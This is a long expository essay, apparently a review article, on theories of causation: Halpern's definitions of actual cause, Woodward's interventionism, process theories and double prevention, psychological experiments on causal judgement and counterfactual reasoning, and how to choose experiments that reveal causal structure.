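Halpern's test keeps Billy's throw, because Billy did throw, and also holds fixed the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. Geneticists can use the same method when a second set of genes becomes active only if the first stops working. They keep the backup genes inactive, as they actually are, then switch off the first set and see whether the trait changes.

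The test requires a variable that would have had a different value if the other candidate had been the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare this to evidence in court. To show that one gunman's shot killed the victim, a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left and that the other gunman's bullet would have entered from the right.

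The 2001 and 2005 definitions allowed tests in which other variables took values they never actually had, such as Billy not throwing. They needed an extra clause to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause, and they still counted some strange things as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 revision fixed that case but gave odd results for some elections. Under it, if 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another, the two losing votes are not causes of the winner's victory, but they become causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes. On Halpern's version they are not causes in either election.

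Halpern's treatment of overdetermination is less natural. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Under Halpern's definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that his definition distinguishes these two cases, and says that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

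### Circularity

The conditions on an intervention use causal terms, so interventionists cannot define causation in terms of anything more basic. Woodward accepts this but argues that we can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. We need to know that the coin toss decided who took the drug and did not affect recovery in some other way, but we don't need to know whether the drug works. If we did, we could not use an experiment to find out.

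Halpern's definition of actual causation raises a similar worry because it starts from a causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the model's equations describe what would happen under every possible intervention, but not what actually happened. The equation for the forest fire is the same whether lightning started it, an arsonist did, or there was no fire.

Luke Glynn has proposed keeping the equations but replacing interventions with Lewis's miracles, which would remove the circularity. Woodward answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracles. Glynn's proposal would also face the difficulty Elga found in Lewis's theory. The circularity seems acceptable if the aim is to learn what experiments show. It is a more serious defect if the aim is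 to learn what causation is, although Kistler, in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the rival accounts achieves a complete reduction either.

### Interventions that nobody could carry out

We cannot move the moon, but the deeper problem is that any physical process that moved it might be fat-handed, meaning that it would also affect the tides directly. A body massive enough to pull the moon out of place would probably pull on the seas as well.

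In Pearl's approach, we can set the moon's gravitational pull to a new value in the equations and calculate the tides. Woodward requires an intervention to be possible in some sense, but it need not be physically possible. For him, it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone changed. This argument is convincing for the moon because the theory is so good. In a field without such a theory, we can learn little about causes by considering an intervention that nobody can perform.

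The two approaches differ when it is unclear what changing the variable would mean. We can write an equation on which being a raven rather than a kitten makes an animal black, and then set its species to "kitten", but nobody has a coherent idea of how a raven could be turned into a kitten. On Woodward's stricter approach, we should replace the claim with one about the genes that control feather colour, which we could imagine altering. Some statisticians have the same doubt about treating race or gender as a cause. Pearl sees a limit when a model covers the entire universe, where "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing outside the model is left to intervene.

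The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionists mistake one way of testing causal claims for what the claims mean. Woodward replies that he doesn't require anyone to run an experiment. A researcher can support a causal claim with observational evidence alone, and that evidence supports a prediction about what an intervention would do.

### Systems that do not come apart

Cartwright also argues that modularity often fails. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, where the shape of a single chamber affects several relationships between air and fuel. A mechanic who reshapes the chamber to change one of these relationships changes others too.

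An interventionist can reply that, to find out what the fuel does, the mechanic should change the amount of fuel and not reshape the chamber. This works if there is some way to set the fuel without disturbing anything else. If every way of setting it also altered the airflow, the equations would not describe separate mechanisms, and the mechanic would need a model with different variables. Cartwright is right that we can't take modularity for granted, so we should check it in each system, but we don't have to give up on interventions.

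A system that compensates for an intervention is not necessarily a counterexample. When a backup gene switches on because the main gene has stopped working, the backup's mechanism is operating normally, and the model only needs an arrow from the main gene to the backup.

### Verdicts that depend on the model

Suppose we model the rock-throwing with only three variables, for whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), and one equation, BS = ST or BT. Suzy and Billy then play identical roles, so no definition can distinguish between them. Both throws are causes under the 2005 definition, and neither is a cause by itself under Halpern's later one. To get the right answer, we need the model that also records whose rock hit the bottle.

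Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that the choice of model is ultimately subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the subjectivity has limits, because once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. After a car crash, an engineer may blame the design of the road and a psychologist may blame the driver's recent break-up, and both can be right about what would have prevented the crash.

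Strevens thinks that defining causation relative to a model makes it a matter of perspective. Woodward answers that X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if at least one model correctly represents it as one. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) explains that this isn't relativism, because the claim's truth depends on what would happen under interventions, which the model only represents.

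Woodward's answer works only if adding detail to a model never turns a cause into a non-cause, and Strevens offers the salty food as a counterexample. He says that in a model that leaves out arteries, the salt counts as an intervention on water drinking, so water counts as a cause of heart disease. Once the model includes arteries, water no longer counts as a cause. McCain argues that the example fails, and Woodward's conditions support him. Salt hardens people's arteries whether or not the model includes them, so feeding people salt was never an intervention on how much water they drank.

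Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the 2005 definition of actual cause, adding variables to a model can switch the verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if the relations among the original variables stay the same. If we consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, and make suitable assumptions about normality, an added variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but nothing added later can turn it back.

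Halpern's newer definition also has to rely on judgments about what is normal. In an example from Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. If one variable represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. But suppose the model has two variables, one for whether the train goes left and one for whether it goes right. We can then hold "goes left" at its actual value of 0 and leave the switch unflipped. The train takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause. Halpern replies that a train that fails to go left when the switch sends it left is less normal than what actually happened. That is true, but his test for Suzy relies on a similar abnormality, because it requires Billy's perfectly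 accurate throw to miss an unprotected bottle.

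## The view that a cause is what produced the outcome, and how people judge

Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. Most people conclude from this that Suzy broke it, without needing to imagine her throw missing. *Process theories* of causation start from this intuition. They hold that C caused E if a continuous physical process ran from C to E and carried something such as force or momentum.

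The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted to distinguish real processes from things that merely look like them. Suppose a rotating lamp in the middle of a round hall sweeps a spot of white light along the wall. If you hold red glass in the beam near the lamp, the light stays red until it reaches the wall. If you hold the glass against the wall, the spot turns red as it crosses the glass and then goes white again. Salmon counted the beam as a causal process and the moving spot as a mere appearance, because only the beam can transmit a change.

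Salmon's test still relied on counterfactuals, because what a beam *can* transmit depends on what would happen if someone altered it. Phil Dowe tried to avoid counterfactuals by appealing to conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay constant in a closed system. For Dowe, a causal process is the path of an object that has such a quantity, and two processes interact causally when they meet and exchange some of it. Salmon later accepted a similar view.

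This view easily handles cases that gave Lewis and Halpern trouble. Suzy's rock passed momentum to the bottle and Billy's passed none, so her throw was the cause. If both rocks hit at once, both passed momentum, so both throws were causes. People tend to say the same. Nobody has to choose variables or decide which alternatives are normal.

But physical contact also transmits things that are irrelevant to the outcome. A billiard cue gives the ball momentum and a smudge of chalk, and the ball carries both into the pocket. We want to say that only the push mattered. The obvious reason is that the ball would have gone in without the chalk, which is a counterfactual.

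### Double prevention

Ned Hall described a case that separates the two ideas. Suzy now flies a bomber, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. An enemy pilot takes off to shoot Suzy down, but Billy shoots the enemy down first, and Suzy bombs her target. She would not have bombed it if Billy had not fired. Yet nothing passes from his guns to the target, which may be many miles away. This is called *double prevention*, because Billy prevents the enemy from preventing the bombing.

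Hall concluded that we use "cause" for two different relations. One is *dependence*, the subject of Lewis's theory, and the other is *production*, in which one event brings about another through a connected series of events. In the example of Billy's shot, the outcome depended on the shot even though the shot didn't produce it. Suzy's rock did produce its outcome, but that outcome didn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock was close behind and would have had the same effect.

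The division also helps with the hiker who ducks under a boulder and walks on. The boulder produced the ducking, but the ducking only stopped the boulder from ending the walk and did not produce the rest of it. Hall thought that if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C, but that dependence need not carry over in this way. We can therefore deny that the boulder caused the rest of the walk and still accept that production carries over.

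A process theorist could say that Billy merely allowed the bombing, and Dowe classed such cases separately as "quasi-causation". But they are common. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, rather than pushing the bullet. If double prevention isn't causation, then nobody has ever caused a death by firing such a gun, which no court would accept.

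### Forces and causal words

The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned the process view into an account of how people choose causal words. In his *force dynamics model*, an agent acts on a patient, which may or may not reach some end state. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, illustrate it with a toy boat on a pool. The boat is the patient, some fans beside the pool are the agent, and hitting a cone in the water is the end state. The right word depends on three facts about the forces:

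| What we say about the fans | Was the boat already heading for the cone? | Did the fans push the way the boat was going? | Did the boat hit the cone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They *caused* the boat to hit it | No | No | Yes |
| They *enabled* the boat to hit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They *prevented* the boat from hitting it | Yes | No | No |
| The boat hit it *despite* them | Yes | No | Yes |

Wolff's participants chose words much as the model predicts. Simply removing a factor doesn't reveal all these distinctions. If the boat would have hit the cone anyway, removing the fans leaves the outcome the same whether they helped or hindered the boat.

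Omissions are harder for the model, since something that doesn't happen exerts no force. In 2010 Wolff and two colleagues added "virtual forces", which would have acted if the situation had been different. The repair is sensible, but it brings counterfactuals back into the model for those cases.

Older experiments on causal judgement gave conflicting results. In 1982, Shultz found that a plausible mechanism swayed adults and children from several cultures far more than information about dependence did. In 2009, Chang found the reverse with a toy train that ran into a house of cards. A person either pushed the train or, when it was already moving, opened a gate that would have stopped it, which is double prevention. Participants rated the two actions about equally, although only the push sent force towards the cards. They gave lower ratings when a second train would have knocked the cards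 down anyway.

### Eighteen collisions

Gerstenberg and his colleagues suspected that people answer causal questions by running a rough physical simulation in their heads. Their *counterfactual simulation model* does this with the kind of software that moves objects around in video games. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. The model takes A out of the scene and lets B roll on from the point where they would have collided. Nobody can be sure where B would have gone, so the model disturbs B's direction slightly at each step and repeats the run many times. Its confidence that A caused the outcome is the share of runs in which the outcome changes:

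P(A caused e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove A)

Here S is everything that happened in the clip, e is what B actually did (going through the gate or missing it), and e′ is what B would have done without A. In an example from *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), B misses the gate in three of four simulated runs without A, so the model's probability that A caused B to go through is 75 per cent.

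In the first test, 41 people watched 18 clips and rated how likely B would have been to go through the gate without A. Another 41 watched the same clips and rated whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The more the first group believed that A had made the difference, the higher the second group's causal ratings were. The two groups' averages correlated almost perfectly (r = .96).

The clips also differed in how the balls actually moved, so a process theorist might still explain the ratings by the collisions alone. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, A knocks B through the gate, and only the position of a brick differs. In the first clip, the brick would have blocked B's original path. In the second, the brick is out of the way, and B would have gone through without A. The 82 participants gave A a high causal rating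 in the first clip and a much lower one in the second.

Other pairs of clips used a "teleport", which moves B from one part of the screen to another. Without A, B would have reached the gate only when the teleport was on. The ratings differed between the two clips even though every object was in the same place in both. People have little everyday experience of teleports, so they were very unlikely to be matching the clips to familiar collisions.

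This is strong evidence against any account of these ratings that uses only the forces between the balls, because those forces were the same within each pair. Production may still play a part. A changed B's path in every clip, and participants might well have said so if asked, but the question was about B reaching the gate, which it would sometimes have done anyway. People who gave causal ratings before any counterfactual question also gave A somewhat more credit in three clips where B would, or might well, have gone in without it. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that these people may have been less sure what would have happened, or paid more attention to how B got there.

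### Where people look

Matching ratings could come from two separate ways of thinking that happen to agree. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded people's eye movements to find out what they do while they watch. They recruited 40 people and kept the 30 with the most complete recordings, ten for each of three questions. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. A second judged whether A caused or prevented the outcome, with no mention of what would have happened otherwise. The third judged only how B's actual path ended, such as whether it went through the middle of the gate.

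Before the balls collided, 22 per cent of eye movements in the counterfactual group and 23 per cent in the causal group landed near the path that B would have taken without A. In the outcome group, only 6 per cent did. Everyone saw the same clips, so the balls' motion can't account for the difference.

Within the causal group, people looked along the imagined path more often when it would have ended near the edge of the gate, where the imagined outcome was harder to judge. The more a person looked along the path, the better the model predicted their ratings (r = .79), although a correlation across ten people is imprecise.

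The main comparison covers only looks made before the collision, when B's path without A was still a possible future. Strictly, then, people were predicting what would happen if A were absent. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that participants knew a causal question was coming and were gathering in advance what they would need to answer it. That is plausible, but it means the finding shows only that people imagine the alternative when they know they must judge a cause, not whether they do so when nobody has asked them anything.

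### Whether and how

Removal works less well when there is more than one possible cause. Gerstenberg and colleagues made 32 clips in which two balls could affect a third, ball E, and asked 41 people how responsible each ball was for what E did. In one clip, a moving ball hits a stationary middle ball, which knocks E through a gate. Without the middle ball, the first would have hit E and sent it through anyway. Participants mostly understood this but still gave the middle ball a good deal of responsibility.

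Double prevention had the opposite result. E rolls straight through the gate while, off to one side, one ball knocks away another that would have blocked E. E would have missed without that collision, yet people gave the ball that cleared the path a fairly low average rating.

The model therefore runs a second test, nudging a ball's starting position very slightly to see whether E's path or timing changes. Removing a ball shows whether it made a difference to the outcome, while nudging it shows whether it affected how the outcome came about, which is close to Lewis's idea of influence. A third test checks whether the ball would have made the difference without the other ball.

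A ball whose removal would have changed nothing about E, not even its timing, gets a baseline rating of about 11 out of 100. For the others, the fitted model adds about 29 points for the removal test, 25 for the nudge and 32 for making the difference alone. If we treat each answer as a plain yes or no, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Ball | Would E have missed without it? | Would a nudge to it have altered E's path or timing? | Would it have made the difference alone? | Rating |
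|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in a chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97 |
| Second in a chain | No | Yes | No | 36 |
| Knocks a blocker away | Yes | No | No | 40 |
| One of two balls that are both needed | Yes | Yes | No | 65 |
| One of two balls that are each enough | No | Yes | Yes | 68 |
| Hits E just before a backup would have | No | Yes | Yes | 68 |

The model uses probabilities, so its predictions are less clear-cut. They correlated with the average ratings at .61 when the model used only the removal test. Adding the nudge raised the correlation to .82, and adding the third test raised it to .87. A rival model that used ten features of what actually happened, such as speed and contact, had a correlation of .77.

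The average rating for double prevention combines two groups, since some people rated the helpful ball very low and others rated it highly. The first group's ratings generally followed the nudge test, while the second group's followed the other two tests. This split looks rather like Hall's two concepts, except that different people lean towards different ones. Gerstenberg also reports that when a person removes the obstacle, people are more likely to say that person caused the outcome if they did it on purpose.

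Gerstenberg and colleagues argue that production needs no separate theory, because a counterfactual about a nudge captures it. Their data can't establish this, because in these clips a ball passes the nudge test exactly when it transferred force to E, directly or through another ball. Transfer of force was also by far the best predictor in the rival model. Participants would have given the same ratings whether they imagined small changes to each ball's position or only noticed what hit what. The eye movements don't settle the question, because that study had only one possible cause and tested only removal.

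Preemption is still a problem for the model. When one ball knocked E in just ahead of a backup, nearly everyone gave the first ball close to the maximum rating and the backup zero. The model gets the backup right but rates the first ball too low, because E would have gone in without it. Gerstenberg accepts that this is unsolved. It is also a problem for his account of causal words, in which "caused" requires a difference to both whether and how the outcome happened, while "affected" requires only one of them. Taken literally, that would mean Suzy's rock affected the bottle but didn't cause it to break, so process theories handle this case better.

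### Undoing

The removal test assumes that people change one thing and leave its causes alone, as Lewis's ban on backtracking requires. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, checked whether people do this. They told students at the University of Texas only that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. They then asked whether A would still have occurred if B had not, and whether D would.

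Someone who reasons backwards will infer from B's absence that A probably didn't occur either, and so neither did C or D. Someone who treats B's absence as an intervention will assume that A still occurred and that C still brought about D. About 80 per cent of the students said that A and D would both still have occurred. When the same description used "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", only 36 per cent said that A would still be true. The students seem to have treated causes differently from logical conditions.

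In a simpler case, component A of a rocketship causes component B to operate. In one group of students, 68 per cent said A would still operate if B were *not operating*. In another group, 89 per cent said A would still operate if B were *prevented* from operating. Very few in either group thought that B would operate without A, so they had understood that A causes B.

The change of wording matters because "not operating" leaves open why B has stopped. It might have stopped because A did, in which case it is sensible to revise one's view of A. "Prevented" means that something from outside stopped B. Sloman and Lagnado conclude that most people follow the rule in Pearl's do-operation, particularly when the question makes the intervention explicit. But the habit is far from universal. In a more complicated problem, about beams of light that activate a robot, only 55 per cent kept their view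 of the earlier event unchanged until the question mentioned a barrier.

### Reasoning backwards

Pearl's example of a firing squad illustrates the disagreement. An officer gives the order, marksmen B and C both fire, and the prisoner dies. On Pearl's account, the prisoner would still have died if B had not fired, because the order would still have stood and C would still have fired. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed instead that we keep the causal laws intact and change whatever events we must. If B always obeys, then if B had not fired, there would have been no order, so C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived.

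People give both answers, and the order of the questions affects which one they give. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) used devices with the same structure as the firing squad. Some participants first judged whether the initial cause would have been different, and others started with the final effect. Those who started with the cause reasoned backwards more often than those who started with the effect, most of whom did not reason backwards.

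In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), Navarre, Quillien and colleagues reanalysed answers from 320 of these participants. In their model, people tend to stick to what they have already said. Someone who has just answered that the officer would not have given the order tends to conclude from this that C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. In the best-fitting version, people carry each earlier answer forward about two-thirds of the time.

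That version also assumes that people reason backwards every time. But they often stop at a cause that nobody mentioned, such as B disobeying. They then treat the officer's order as unchanged and give the same answer as Pearl's account. On this explanation, the wording in the rocketship study matters because "prevented" directs people to an outside cause, while "not operating" leaves them to find a cause themselves.

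Sloman and Lagnado's results are weaker evidence that people imagine interventions than they seem, because a person who mentally cuts the link between A and B and a person who imagines that the link failed will both say that A still operates. Navarre and colleagues found that a model of backward reasoning with memory for earlier answers predicted held-out data better than a model of interventions with the same memory. But the comparison rests on one experiment, and the backward-reasoning model has ten adjustable parameters. The evidence that question order affects answers is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of that effect.

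### Which alternatives come to mind

Participants in the ball studies were told which object to think about. Outside the laboratory, people have to choose which causes to consider, and they favor some over others. After a forest fire, people blame the match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Psychologists and philosophers have long explained this by *normality*: people readily imagine an unusual event not happening but seldom imagine the usual background being different.

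Tadeg Quillien proposes that people make this choice by imagining a range of ways things could have gone and judging each cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across that range. Suppose oxygen is present in 99 of every 100 imagined situations and a lit match in 10, independently of each other, and there is a fire whenever both are present. The match then correlates with the fire at about .99 and the oxygen at about .03. The fire depends on both, but the oxygen's correlation is low because it is almost always present, whether or not there is a fire.

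People's judgments depend on which alternatives they imagine. Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed that people imagine a mixture of what actually happened and what generally happens. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, illustrates this with a cook whose bacon sets off a smoke detector and annoys the neighbours. The cook makes bacon on half of all days and did so today. If actual and general facts count equally, the chance of bacon in the imagined alternatives is 75 per cent, midway between 50 and 100. Given the other probabilities in the example, the chance that the cook made bacon is 25 per cent on an unspecified day when the detector is silent, but 39 per cent for today if the detector had stayed silent.

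Lucas and Kemp's mixture describes people's answers without explaining how they reach them. The 2026 paper proposes that people start from what actually happened and take a limited number of random steps away from it. If they take only a few steps, they imagine worlds much like the actual one, but with enough steps the imagined worlds reflect what generally happens and no longer depend on what actually happened.

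To compare the models, Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C usually causes D. Each student then made 56 judgements about mice in general, how particular mice might have been different, and which hormone was responsible for D. The mixture and the step-by-step model fitted about equally well, and one of the two fitted best for about 70 per cent of students. A model that leaves out what actually happened fitted best for another 21 per cent, who hardly distinguished "if this mouse had lacked B" from "if a mouse lacks B".

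Both leading models matched the average judgements closely, with correlations of about .95, but predicted individual students' judgements much less well. They also missed a pattern in the averages for questions about what would have happened without C to a mouse that had C but not B. The models assigned some probability to B being present in that case. Students seem to have assumed that B would stay absent, and so judged D less likely than the models predicted. This assumption holds fixed a fact that C doesn't affect, as Pearl's rule requires.

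The weight people give to the actual facts also varies widely between tasks. In the mouse experiment the typical student gave them about a quarter of the weight, whereas the best model of the firing-squad answers gave them nearly all of it. The hormones in the mice only "usually" cause one another, so students had more reason to think things might have gone differently. Until someone can predict this weight, the models can fit people's judgements in a new situation better than they can forecast them.

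## Choosing experiments that reveal structure

Rehder and colleagues told their students which hormone affects which. A biologist who has only the mice must find this out by choosing which hormones to manipulate. Some manipulations would settle the question at once, while others would reveal nothing no matter how many times the biologist repeated them.

### Three graphs that fit the same observations

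Suppose that A, B and C are all correlated, but that A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. Three causal graphs produce this pattern:

- A → B → C
- A ← B → C
- A ← B ← C

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, illustrate the chain A → B → C with bronchitis, which causes a cough, which causes insomnia. Once you know whether Jim has a cough, learning that he has bronchitis doesn't help you predict how he will sleep. That would also be true if the cough caused both the bronchitis and the insomnia, or if the insomnia caused the cough and the cough caused the bronchitis. Records of the three variables would not rule out these two alternatives, and we reject them because of our medical knowledge.

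The graphs A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C split up the same probabilities in different ways. In A → B → C, the probability of any combination of values is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). But P(A) × P(B | A) is the probability of A and B together, which we can also write as P(B) × P(A | B). Substituting this gives P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B), the formula for A ← B → C. Rewriting P(B) × P(C | B) in the same way gives the formula for A ← B ← C. The three graphs are called *observationally equivalent* because any frequencies one can produce, the other two can produce as well.

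Observation can still rule out some graphs. In A → B ← C, the variables A and C are unrelated until you look only at cases with the same B. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if a car won't start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. No graph in the list above produces that pattern. But many graphs are left to sort through. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015), in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, report 25 possible graphs without loops for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

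In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from observations. If two models fit the data perfectly but disagree about the results of 40 per cent of the possible interventions, then for some system consistent with the data, any such method will be wrong on average about at least 20 per cent of those interventions. Further observations lower this limit only if they include situations that the earlier ones missed.

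### What a test is worth

The three graphs differ in what happens when someone sets a variable. Suppose they are equally likely, every variable starts off, and turning a variable on always turns on its effects:

| Test | If A → B → C | If A ← B → C | If A ← B ← C | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on A | B and C come on | Nothing else comes on | Nothing else comes on | 0.92 bits |
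| Turn on B | C comes on | A and C come on | A comes on | 1.58 bits |
| Turn on C | Nothing else comes on | Nothing else comes on | A and B come on | 0.92 bits |

Turning on B identifies the graph in one go. Turning on A tells you only whether the graph is A → B → C.

The last column measures *information gain*, the amount by which a test can be expected to reduce uncertainty. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, write it as

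EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ P(y | a) × H(G | a, y)

Here a is the test, y is a possible result, and the sum runs over all the results. H(G) is the uncertainty about which graph is right, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Three equally likely graphs give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Turning on B removes all the uncertainty. Turning on A has a one-third chance of removing all of it and a two-thirds chance of leaving two equally likely graphs, or one bit of uncertainty. The expected remainder is 0.67 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits.

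The best test also depends on what you already believe. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* (Jiang and Lucas, 2024) describes a child who has two batteries and a light that comes on if at least one good battery is in the circuit. If all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely, testing one battery gains 1 bit of information and testing both together gains 0.81. If the child is instead 70 per cent sure that both batteries are dead, and thinks the other three combinations equally likely, testing both gains 0.88 bits and testing one gains 0.72. If the light needs two good batteries, testing one alone gains nothing. In two experiments, Jiang and Lucas found that people learn general rules of this sort in one problem and use them to choose tests in the next.

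Changing one thing at a time, as schools teach children to do, works well when several things might matter but is slow when few do. Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2023) note in *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* that it is not always the best strategy. If exactly one of eight switches works a light, trying a single switch gains 0.54 bits of information on average, while turning on four at once gains one bit. Halving the remaining switches each time always finds the right one in three tests, whereas trying them one by one can take seven.

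An investigator may not need to identify a single graph. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose running any permitted intervention on which the remaining models disagree, discarding the models that predicted wrongly, and repeating until no permitted intervention would separate the rest. If the true model was among the initial candidates, every remaining model then correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention, including those that nobody ran. Otherwise, this guarantee can fail without any sign.

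### How many experiments are enough

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments it takes to recover a whole graph. In each experiment, the investigator randomises some variables and records every variable in enough cases to know exactly which are related.

An experiment reveals different things about a pair of variables depending on whether it randomises one, both or neither. Randomising one shows whether it directly affects the other. If it doesn't, the other might still affect it, but the experiment can't show this because randomising a variable cuts it off from its own causes. Randomising neither shows whether the two are directly linked, but not necessarily in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the link between them. To be sure about a pair, the investigator must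 either randomise each variable in separate experiments while leaving the other alone, or randomise one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

If the investigator can randomise only one variable at a time, finding the causal structure of N variables takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, when every variable is linked to every other. After N − 2 experiments, the investigator still hasn't randomised two of the variables, so no experiment has tested which of them affects the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't improve this worst case, but it can save time when the graph has fewer arrows.

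Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, is far quicker. The number needed is then log₂ N + 1, rounded down. For eight variables, this plan takes four experiments instead of seven:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | None |

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and not the other. The fourth is needed because the first three all randomise variable 8, so they would never show that another variable affects it. With seven variables, three experiments are enough. With 1,000 variables, the investigator needs 10 experiments, compared with 999 when randomising one variable at a time.

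If each experiment can randomise at most k of the N variables, and k is less than half of N, the number of experiments is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k. For 64 variables and a limit of eight, this comes to 19, compared with 63 when randomising one variable at a time and seven with no limit.

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that there is no bias in which cases get into the sample. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume unlimited data, and describe their results as a standard for judging practical strategies, which will usually need more experiments. They conjecture that if there are hidden common causes, N experiments would be enough when each intervenes on one variable, or 2 log₂ N when each can intervene on several.

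Bramley and colleagues give a case where setting one variable at a time isn't enough. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and you want to know whether A also affects C directly. If every cause always produces its effect, turning on A turns on B, and C comes on whether or not A affects it directly. To find out, you have to turn on A while holding B off. This doesn't contradict the N − 1 result, which relies on some randomness in the system. If B sometimes fails to follow A, you can check whether C still comes on in those cases.

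### Effects that cancel

The counts above also assume that variables are unrelated only when the graph implies that they are. The contraceptive pill whose two effects cancelled would break this assumption, and so would a heating system that adjusts itself to an outdoor thermometer:

- Heating = Cold + U
- Room temperature = Heating − Cold + V

U stands for people adjusting the controls, and V for things like open windows. When it gets one unit colder outside, the room loses one unit of warmth through the walls and gains one from the radiators. Substituting the equation for heating into the one for room temperature leaves U + V, so the room's temperature doesn't depend on the weather.

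An experimenter could put the house in a climate chamber, randomise the outdoor temperature and find no effect on the room temperature. Testing a thousand more houses would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong answer. Observations alone would be more misleading, because the weather and the room temperature would each be related to the heating but not to each other. That is the pattern expected from Cold → Heating ← Room temperature, so a researcher who trusted it would conclude that warm rooms turn the heating up.

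Randomising the heating reveals the missing link, because colder weather now cools the room. But the rules for pairs then imply that the room affects the weather, since the two are directly linked and randomising the weather showed no effect on the room. Common sense would alert the experimenter to this error, but it might not if the variables were genes or hormones. As with the pill, the surest check is to hold the variable in between fixed, which requires someone to suspect that the heating matters.

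The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. This is reasonable where nothing has tuned the strengths of the effects, but it is a poor defence for systems tuned to cancel disturbances, such as thermostats or bodies that regulate their temperature and blood sugar. When data are limited, effects that nearly cancel can mislead as badly as effects that cancel exactly.

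### Gene networks

Biologists can suppress genes one at a time in large numbers of cells and measure the activity of the others, which makes genetics a good test of whether interventions help in practice. In 2022, Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues released CausalBench, a benchmark with more than 200,000 measurements of cells in which a gene had been suppressed. Methods for recovering the network of effects among genes did no better when they used the interventions than when they used only observations of unaltered cells, although interventions do help on simulated data. Many of the methods also performed poorly with so many genes. Methods entered in a 2023 contest on the same benchmark did clearly better, which suggests that the first result was at least partly due to weaknesses in the earlier methods.

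The true network is unknown, so the benchmark scores a proposed arrow partly by whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of the other. Both direct and indirect effects can pass this test. Biological interventions also seldom affect only their intended targets. For protein levels measured under various perturbations, models that estimate what each perturbation affected fit the data better than models that assume it affected only its target.

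### Watching and doing

Lagnado and Sloman asked 33 Brown University students to find out how simulated systems worked. In one version, high temperature caused high pressure in a rocket and high pressure caused a launch, each with a probability of 80 per cent, and neither effect occurred without its cause. Each student watched 50 tests of one system. For another system with the same structure, they ran 50 tests themselves, setting one of the two earlier variables each time. They then chose among five graphs.

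After watching, the students strongly favoured a graph in which temperature and pressure were separate causes of the launch. Yet the pressure had never been high when the temperature was low, which would be very odd if the two were unrelated. After running the tests themselves, more students chose the right graph than any other, but as a group their answers were still not reliably different from guesses. They did notice more than before, as 19 of the 33 judged the launch equally likely at a given pressure whatever the temperature, compared with eight after watching.

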